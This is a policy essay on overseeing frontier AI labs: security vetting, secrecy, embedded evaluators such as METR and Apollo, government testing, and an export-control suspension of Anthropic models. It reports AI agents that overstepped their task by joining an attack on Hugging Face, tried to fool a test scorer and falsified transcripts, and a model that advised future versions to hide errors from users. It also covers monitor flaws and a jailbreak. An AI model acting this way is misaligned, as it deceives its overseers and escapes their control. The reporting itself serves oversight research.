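The closest real event to the May episode came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals. RUSI reports that the order came three days after Fable 5's launch and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the national-security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. To be sure of complying, it switched off both models for every customer.

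This was an export control, so nobody examined the employees' loyalty or their opinions on safety. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, calls it an escalation in the use of such controls to limit foreigners' access to frontier models. The episode shows that the US government can cut off a laboratory's foreign staff from a model by letter. Some of those employees may have been the right people to investigate the suspected flaw, but no public evidence shows whether they were.

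There is also no good evidence that vetting would remove worried researchers at a higher rate than others. None of the 13 clearance guidelines mentions views on AI. Still, a researcher who has said that she would go to the press about a dangerous model has given an adjudicator a reason for doubt. Other researchers might not want to work under secrecy rules and so never apply.

In a hypothetical laboratory of 200 researchers, 40 are seriously worried about the models. If vetting excludes 40 per cent of the worried group and 20 per cent of the rest, 152 researchers remain, 24 of them worried. The worried share falls only from 20 to about 16 per cent, but there are 16 fewer people who might refuse to stay quiet.

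Supporters of vetting see the same workforce as a security risk. Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* asserts that a large fraction of frontier researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and it treats this as an insider threat because Beijing is known to put pressure on people through their families and finances. A researcher exposed to such pressure may also be the best person to find a fault. If she is refused clearance, the laboratory loses her help, but clearing her brings a risk of theft. Letting her work on safety without access to the weights or the main training methods would ease this tradeoff, if the information she needs can be kept separate from them.

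### Secret methods and secret risks

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness. He thought that announcing progress would make competitors race harder, and that it was safest for responsible people to reach AGI first. He now believes that competitors are already racing about as hard as they can, and that even responsible people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

He doesn't want laboratories to publish their weights, and under his compromise terrorists still wouldn't get the model. But the public would know what the latest systems can do, and scientists could study them and criticise the company's safety case, a document explaining why it believes a system is safe. Employees could also criticise the safety case in public without the company's prior approval.

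Different secrets protect different things, as the table shows.

| Information | What secrecy can protect | What disclosure can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Keeps the model out of thieves' hands | Deeper research, some of which is possible through controlled access |
| Training methods | A lead over competitors | Lets auditors look for hidden goals |
| What the model can do | Stops rivals from learning what is possible | Gives hospitals, legislators and others time to prepare |
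| Test failures and incidents | Hides a weakness until the company fixes it | Lets other laboratories check their own models |
| Who decides, and what officials have asked for | Sometimes an intelligence operation, often only reputations | Lets legislators and the public object |

A laboratory could publish much of the information in the last three rows without revealing how it trained the model. For example, it could disclose that a model had deceived its testers, how often, and which executive had approved its continued use. A competitor would learn little from this about building a better model.

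But safety findings cannot always be separated from information that helps competitors or attackers. To warn that a training technique makes models deceptive, a laboratory has to identify the technique, which other laboratories may want to use for its benefits. Attackers can follow a full description of a way around a model's safeguards until the company fixes the flaw. Even when a laboratory announces a new ability without giving details, competitors learn that it is achievable.

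Kokotajlo answers that China will find out through spying anyway. He says Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project while it was still hidden from Congress. That argument depends on the laboratories having poor security. If intelligence agencies helped them keep spies out, China would learn something new from publication. The argument also doesn't account for American competitors and developers of freely downloadable models, who presumably don't spy the way the Soviet Union did.

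His ten thousand outside researchers are another weakness. Some could be working for a competitor or a foreign state, and a company can use another company's model to help train its own, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing. Monitoring would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

Secrecy is hardest to reconcile with auditing. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty (a hidden tendency to serve one person) may not find it by asking the model questions. According to Forethought, auditors should ideally see the training data, the code for the training algorithms and a detailed history of changes to the code that produced the data. These are the methods Aschenbrenner most wants to protect. A laboratory can therefore keep its methods from the public without preventing public debate about risk, but a thorough independent audit requires showing them to someone outside the company.

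Where publication would be dangerous, Forethought wants the full information to go at least to a significant number of employees, executive-branch officials, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. Everyone else would get redacted versions of some documents. Each extra group raises the chance of a leak but makes it harder for one person to control what the others know.

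The conflict comes from security rules that stop people from seeing a laboratory's work, but other security measures avoid it. Forethought wants several people to review all the code used to develop a model, and different teams to control different stages of the work. It also wants laboratories to store a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that they can later detect tampering. Such rules, some of which Aschenbrenner also favours, stop both foreign spies and chief executives from altering a model alone.

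### The companies were secretive already

Kokotajlo's own experience is a good reply to the case against security services. In August 2024 he told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had developed a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that its communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. This is one former employee's account, but if it is accurate, commercial secrecy had already spread from methods to risks without the involvement of intelligence officers.

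Removing the security services would not make a laboratory open. Forethought noted in April 2025 that companies had no duty to tell the public about the capabilities of models they used internally. A government official on the premises might learn about a dangerous model months before anyone else outside the company.

An official might also restrain the executives. Forethought thinks they are the people most likely to plant secret loyalties in a model, and it recommends more government oversight of the laboratories. It also says private companies should not be allowed to develop AI-enabled weapons powerful enough for a coup without government supervision. A chief executive would find it harder to train a model to obey only him if a competent official were reviewing the code. The case against security services is weak if it leaves him with no outside check.

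How well that official can act as a check depends on whom she answers to. An NSA officer reports through a chain of command that ends with the president, so she may be able to stop a chief executive but is badly placed to stop the White House. Forethought's proposals call for legislators to share in the oversight, along with courts if there is a single national project, so an officer who could report only to her agency would not meet them.

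Published rules would help as well. RUSI points out that the EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under powers set out in public law, while a classified threshold determines which models are examined under the American scheme. Some details of a hacking test have to stay secret, but the government could still publish who may demand access, for how long and how a company can object.

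Forethought also recommends contracts that let both the company and the government veto a particularly dangerous project or deployment. That would conflict with the White House's instruction that no company should be able to switch off AI systems that national-security staff depend on.

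## The case for civilian evaluators inside the laboratories

An NSA officer who finds a danger inside a laboratory reports it to her agency, and the public may never hear of it. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people who run them, wants laboratories to admit civilians who publish their findings. Its principles of 30 September 2026 centre on checking a company's specific safety claims and reporting the results publicly.

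Civilian evaluators get their influence from what they can tell legislators, customers and other researchers, since they can't fine a company or arrest anyone. An agreement that gives them full access but lets the company rewrite their report would therefore be worth little.

### What tests of a finished model miss

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model around the time of its release, by sending it tasks over the internet. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026), a Californian non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. OpenAI let METR query the final version and a version without the usual guardrails, and read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account.

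Apollo's main objection is that pre-release testing comes too late. Developers save many copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and a pre-release test covers only the last one. Apollo argued on 29 September that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. In the attack, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time.

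METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports Apollo on this point. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an evaluator who tested only released models would never have seen it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had already tested in June, but on a suite of software tasks, which is very different from watching a thousand agents exchange messages.

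Apollo Research uses the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test, and says this ability makes a good result weaker evidence that the model behaves well in ordinary use. Evaluators with access to records from training and everyday internal use can compare them with the test results.

Such records can contain evidence of unsafe behaviour and of gaps in testing, as OpenAI's own discoveries show. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI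 paused access while it built new tests and better monitoring.

OpenAI found both problems without embedded evaluators, so these cases show the value of studying training and internal use, but not that outsiders must do it. Apollo Research gives two reasons for involving outsiders. First, a company can't easily prove that a training run was sound, because the proof lies in records it wants to keep from competitors. An outsider could read those records and publish only the conclusion. Second, detecting "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions, is not central to selling a product, so one outside team could develop the expertise and use it at several companies. Apollo concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than any outsider can. It also says that sharing a team this way works only if many companies agree to such reviews.

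An embedded evaluator would have more evidence than an outside tester, but might still be unable to predict what a new model will do. Alex Mallen, of the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about anything beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as testers move from a single model to groups of agents.

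### What METR learned about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside their assigned task, but they joined anyway.

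METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. They could already work out the answers, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not built that check into its version of the test. A company that responded to the attack only by guarding its answer keys more closely would not have addressed the agents' attempt to fool the scorer.

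METR also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the records of what each agent did. Every case it found was a small experiment. But any evaluator, whether at METR or the NSA, relies on transcripts and now has to consider that the model may have altered them.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days investigating at OpenAI, over three visits. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied more, for a total of around 1,300. On the third visit, the researchers learned that a recurring term they had taken for a stage of one of the agents' projects was an agent's name, and usually meant an agent that had coordinated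 much of the work. If the team had left after the two days originally planned, this error would probably have gone into the report.

OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation could cover. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. METR was not to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern, nor was it to judge OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies. An evaluator working inside the laboratory would most want to pursue these excluded questions.

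OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. METR said it had marked every important redaction. It also admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions.

The evidence was too long for three people to read, so METR did much of the analysis with agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed errors and overly charitable readings of the attackers' behaviour in the agents' work, and it couldn't rule out that some of that work was deliberately misleading. This is a serious weakness, and hiring more evaluators would only partly fix it, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

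METR published its account on 26 August, four weeks after agreeing the terms with OpenAI. This is good evidence that outsiders with enough data can explain an incident quickly and in public. It doesn't show that outsiders could have prevented the attack, because METR arrived afterwards.

A separate pilot that summer offers some evidence about prevention. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in live use, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators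 could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

### What the companies promised and what they agreed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to let independent observers work inside the company and evaluate its most powerful models. He made the pledge in an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI and spoke of "employee-like access". At the end of the month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the president and leading AI companies that includes a commitment to use an independent external auditor or evaluator.

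Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* lists red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), alignment assessments and tests of safeguards among the partnership's tasks. Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's" but said the details were still being worked out.

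AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting minimum conditions for independence. One condition was that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratory it examines.

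Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* describes a joint business group, announced in December 2025, that was to train around 30,000 professionals. Accenture therefore earns money by helping customers use the models it is supposed to examine. Its people may still do honest work, but a damaging report about Claude could hurt both firms' sales.

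METR has a stronger claim to independence. It says it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, although companies give it model access and usage credits. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams have. Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute these publicly without revealing the removed text. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according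 to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Reaching these terms took some bargaining. Days before the October announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the METR talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

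METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access at Anthropic. The company is developing two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier would receive less information but could publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier would investigate narrow questions and would need Anthropic's permission to publish. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report.

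OpenAI announced its agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to test four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Anyone reading the model's reasoning would be able to detect it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and the two organisations have agreed in outline on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, a non-profit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models,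 will help monitor and debug training runs.

All these evaluators remain employees of their own organisations. They differ mainly in who pays, who receives the findings and what the company can remove.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Who pays | Who receives the findings | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models and safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic, with some public reporting planned | More limited rights than METR's |
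| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | METR | Anthropic and the public | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Unconfirmed | OpenAI and the public, in two reports | Own conclusions; OpenAI can remove confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run; probably monitoring too | METR | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI redacts confidential information first |
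| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests | Unconfirmed | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI redacts confidential information first |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Unconfirmed | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | Publishes some findings as work proceeds |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contracting for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money is a sign of independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy Goodfire, which makes it an odd choice of independent assessor. Goodfire may well make the models safer by helping OpenAI's engineers find faults, but that work doesn't tell the public whether OpenAI's claims are true.

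### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

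Apollo's terms also limit how it can use what employees say. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that her team turned off a safety monitor for a week to save money. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published gossip, but the engineer may keep quiet because she knows her employer will be asked about what she said.

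OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because supplying it is technically infeasible, but not merely because the material is unfavourable. That promise is valuable, but Apollo will often have to take OpenAI's word for the reason because it can't inspect the withheld material.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

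The access is considerable. Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and read training records, which it could not do from outside. OpenAI's own employees do not see everything either, as the company's rules about discussing o1 showed. But most employees can talk to a colleague on another team without asking management, so the agreements fall short of the ordinary meaning of "employee-like". Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI has not met the pledge, and he notes that OpenAI's announcement cites the White House Accord but not Altman's September promise. He still welcomes the programme, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily, and hopes it will lead to fuller access.

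Evaluators' right to publish has improved since June, when OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's whole post. Apollo can now publish an unfavourable conclusion and explain how redactions weaken the evidence for it. No law sets a minimum for these rights, so OpenAI could widen or narrow them in its next round of agreements.

### What nuclear plants and banks teach

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian agency, began placing resident inspectors at power plants in 1978. It has long kept at least two at each site and normally reassigns them within seven years to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect. Its rules require plant owners to give inspectors immediate access, equivalent to that of regular employees, and free office space if asked. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

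This is the "employee-level access" that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, but with legal force. Plant owners pay for most of the commission's work through compulsory fees, yet they cannot choose their inspectors or remove them for writing an unfavourable report. Company funding therefore doesn't rule out independence if the company has no say over who receives the money. The letter that Hinton signed similarly forbids payments that depend on an evaluator's findings, but not all payment. The pooled funding that Anthropic favours would come closer to the nuclear model if someone other than the laboratories chose the evaluators.

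Resident inspectors still miss problems. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid while inspectors were stationed there. Workers discovered it during repairs in 2002. The inspectors could go anywhere employees could, but nobody had followed up on the warning signs in time.

Anthropic prefers to compare METR's team with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, noting that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with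 internal documents. His objection applies most strongly to anyone who treats a clean report as proof that the laboratory is safe. Six people can still find serious faults, as two people did during the summer pilot at OpenAI.

The history of bank supervision also contains a warning about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Carmen Segarra joined the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2011 and worked as an examiner inside Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change the finding and fired her in 2012 because she refused. The New York Fed denied any connection between her findings and her firing, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and journalists published excerpts in which supervisors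 sounded reluctant to confront Goldman.

According to Segarra, the decisive pressure came from her own employer, not from Goldman Sachs. Even if an agreement with METR prevents Anthropic from vetoing a report, a cautious manager at METR could still soften it to preserve the relationship. To its credit, METR has openly described this kind of pressure, which grows as it works with more laboratories. An evaluation group could reduce the risk by letting individual researchers publish a dissent, or by having the final text approved by staff who don't negotiate with the company.

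Rotating evaluators between AI companies is harder than rotating inspectors between nuclear plants. Inspectors can move with little commercial harm, but AI companies fear that evaluators will take proprietary methods to rivals. Long postings at one company would ease that fear but increase the risk of capture. Suitable people are also scarce, and METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect the oversight of both. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

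### What evaluators cannot do without clearances

Most of the work described so far involves trade secrets, which Anthropic can show to METR on whatever terms it likes. It can't do the same with classified information.

An uncleared evaluator can't evaluate a model on a classified network. METR's researchers may study how Mythos behaves inside Anthropic, but not what it does in an NSA operation. An uncleared outsider also can't check how well OpenAI's cleared staff monitor the Pentagon's use of its models, examine the NSA's classified benchmark or read an intelligence warning about the laboratory.

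Tests for nuclear-weapons knowledge are another gap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessment may be particularly helpful in classified areas because companies may lack the data or expertise. But assessors need clearances to work in those areas, so in practice they are often government testers.

Civilian groups could seek clearances for a few of their people. The citizenship rule could be awkward for Apollo, which began in London. The cleared researchers would also need the government's permission to continue, even when they might need to criticise how an agency uses a model.

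Civilian evaluators who obtained clearances would also lose much of the freedom to publish that makes them attractive. Apollo's idea of reading secret records and publishing only the conclusion might work for some classified uses, but the government, not the laboratory, would decide how much of the conclusion was secret. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction by Anthropic. A cleared evaluator who objected to a government redaction could sometimes say so, but not if the agency's use of the model was itself classified.

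METR proposed in October that developers be transparent about redactions and limits on evaluators' access. A laboratory could do this for classified work without revealing secrets, provided the government had already acknowledged the contract. The evaluators' report would then state that they had not examined the model's use on the agency's networks, so readers would know that its conclusions did not cover that use.

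## What government testing access has added so far

Government testers can examine risks that METR and Apollo cannot, because they hold clearances and can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking. Several laboratories also let them test models before release. If a tester discovers that a model can break into a power company's network, the discovery protects nobody until the laboratory fixes the problem, someone tells the power company, or somebody delays the release, though supporters of the agencies count such testing as oversight.

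US officials tested many models, but by late 2026 they were telling the public very little about the results. In June they also forced a laboratory to withdraw its two best models, using export law rather than a testing scheme.

### Five agreements with the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department's testing centre made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before deployment and other research. By then, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

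Developers often give the centre a version of the model with reduced guardrails. With the usual guardrails in place, the model may refuse to write an attack, and the tester learns only how well it refuses. Testing the reduced version shows what someone could get from the model if they stole its weights or found a way past the guardrails.

The new agreements also allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. A cleared tester there could compare a model's answers about a weapon with secret design data that she could not show to the company's uncleared staff.

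Some of the best public evidence that this testing helps comes from 2025, when OpenAI said the centre's staff had found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take control of the session. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. The testers didn't need legal power to achieve this, but the result depended on OpenAI wanting to fix the flaws.

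They could have done little about a company that didn't, because the agreements are voluntary and the centre has no authority to block a release. It can warn the developer and other officials, and until 2026 it could also embarrass a company by publishing a report.

### The NSA's secret threshold

The executive order of 2 June moved much of the work towards the security agencies. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body that helps defend government networks, 60 days to design a testing scheme. It required them only to consult the Commerce Department.

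Suppose a laboratory plans to give a new model to twenty banks and software companies on 1 October. Under the scheme, it could give the government access from 1 September. Testers would measure the model's hacking ability, and the NSA's director would decide whether it was high enough for the model to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials could share their assessment with the laboratory and help it choose which companies got the model first. The laboratory could go ahead on 1 October whatever the testers had found.

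The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that hacks poorly but deceives its developers would stay below the threshold, and nobody running the scheme would have to investigate the deception. The White House told the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but did not require them to publish anything or inform Congress.

The order rules out using the scheme for compulsory licensing, but it does not change officials' powers under other laws, which became important ten days later.

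On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Bethesda, Maryland, that the agency wanted "access to all the models". DiMolfetta described the NSA as having a key role in the voluntary programme. But Kosiba's remarks were about acquiring AI as well as testing it. He said rapid improvement was pushing the agency to obtain and use the technology more aggressively, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. He did not confirm that any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model, or that the 30-day arrangement was fully working.

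ExecutiveGov lists several forms the access could take. The NSA could use a service hosted by the company, which would leave the weights with the company but might let the company see what the agency asked. The agency could instead run a copy in a government-controlled environment, which would keep its questions private but create another place from which someone could steal the weights. It could also use a model to test the security of classified networks, which would make the NSA more a user of the model than its examiner.

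In August the White House told leading developers that the programme would exclude models released with publicly available weights, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. A company can repair or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for the models that the programme excludes. The NSA can download such a model on the day it appears, but by then everyone else can too.

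### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed that the framework was ready and that the administration would discuss it with companies that week, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Tucker (2026) noted in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could still influence how companies develop and use advanced AI.

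The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September. By then Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive". The public knew that at least one model had gone through the process only because the head of the company selling it had said so. Neither the companies nor the government have to publish the results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

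The government has good reason to keep some of the tests secret. A developer that knew the exact hacking tasks could train its model on them, which would make the scores meaningless, and a foreign service could learn which capabilities worry the NSA most. But these risks don't justify hiding the rules for taking part or the steps that follow a bad result. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, wrote to the White House asking for the framework. Tim Harper of the center said the public had a right to know how the government interprets the law.

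Without the rules, outsiders cannot tell whether a laboratory that submits a model has accepted serious scrutiny or merely given the NSA an early look.

### The one forced withdrawal

The Commerce Department's 12 June order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest case of the US government stopping a frontier model. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos, with extra guardrails.

The order followed a report from a "trusted partner" that had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's guardrails. The partner was Amazon, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Hadas Gold, 2026). Government testers had examined the same guardrails before the launch. Anthropic said that US officials, the UK institute, private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking them, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a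 very broad range of hacking abilities.

This does not show that the government's testers did poor work. According to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026), Anthropic said that Amazon's method, or at least the one that officials described to it, was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The company said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same without any bypass, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the flaw down, and the government did not publish its own assessment. Still, the government had taken part in the testing in the weeks before the launch, and that had not settled how much risk was acceptable, even among officials.

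The Commerce Department eased the limits on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest four days later. In return, Anthropic added classifiers to detect harmful hacking requests, which temporarily send some ordinary coding work to an older model as well. It also promised to let the government evaluate models before release, share information about jailbreaks and misuse, and devote resources to joint safety research, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the department reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

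Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Less than a month earlier, the president had ruled out using the testing scheme to make companies seek approval. The government's power to require approval came from export law instead, although Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, note that using export controls this way raised legal questions.

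OpenAI received no such order, but in late June it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved, at the government's request. The company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

The state can therefore quickly delay an American model. But the decisions came from the Commerce Department and the White House, so the episode is weak evidence for placing intelligence agencies in laboratories. It is also a poor model of oversight, because the order arrived in a private letter that gave Anthropic no specific details of the danger. When officials withhold their reasons, a company can't easily correct a fault, and legislators can't judge whether a ban was justified.

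### CAISSI moves closer to the White House

The testing centre hired a director in April, but he was gone within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since then, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

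The Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a separate account from October, which cites a current White House official and is consistent with the AP's report. According to that account, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier.

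The White House official said the reason was that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to the people deciding AI policy. That is a reasonable aim, because a test showing that a model can help someone build a biological weapon is more useful if the result reaches an official who can act on it. Some people also told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and money.

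Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. The reporting gives no example of this, but outsiders would have trouble spotting one because the reports are no longer public. A centre would be easier to trust if it answered to the White House and published its results.

More money would not solve every problem. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. Older tests checked only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass despite a serious mistake, such as sending the passenger's passport details to the wrong company. Testers have to read through the agent's steps to notice such mistakes, and cleared staff at the NSA face the same difficulty as civilians.

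### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names three other members:

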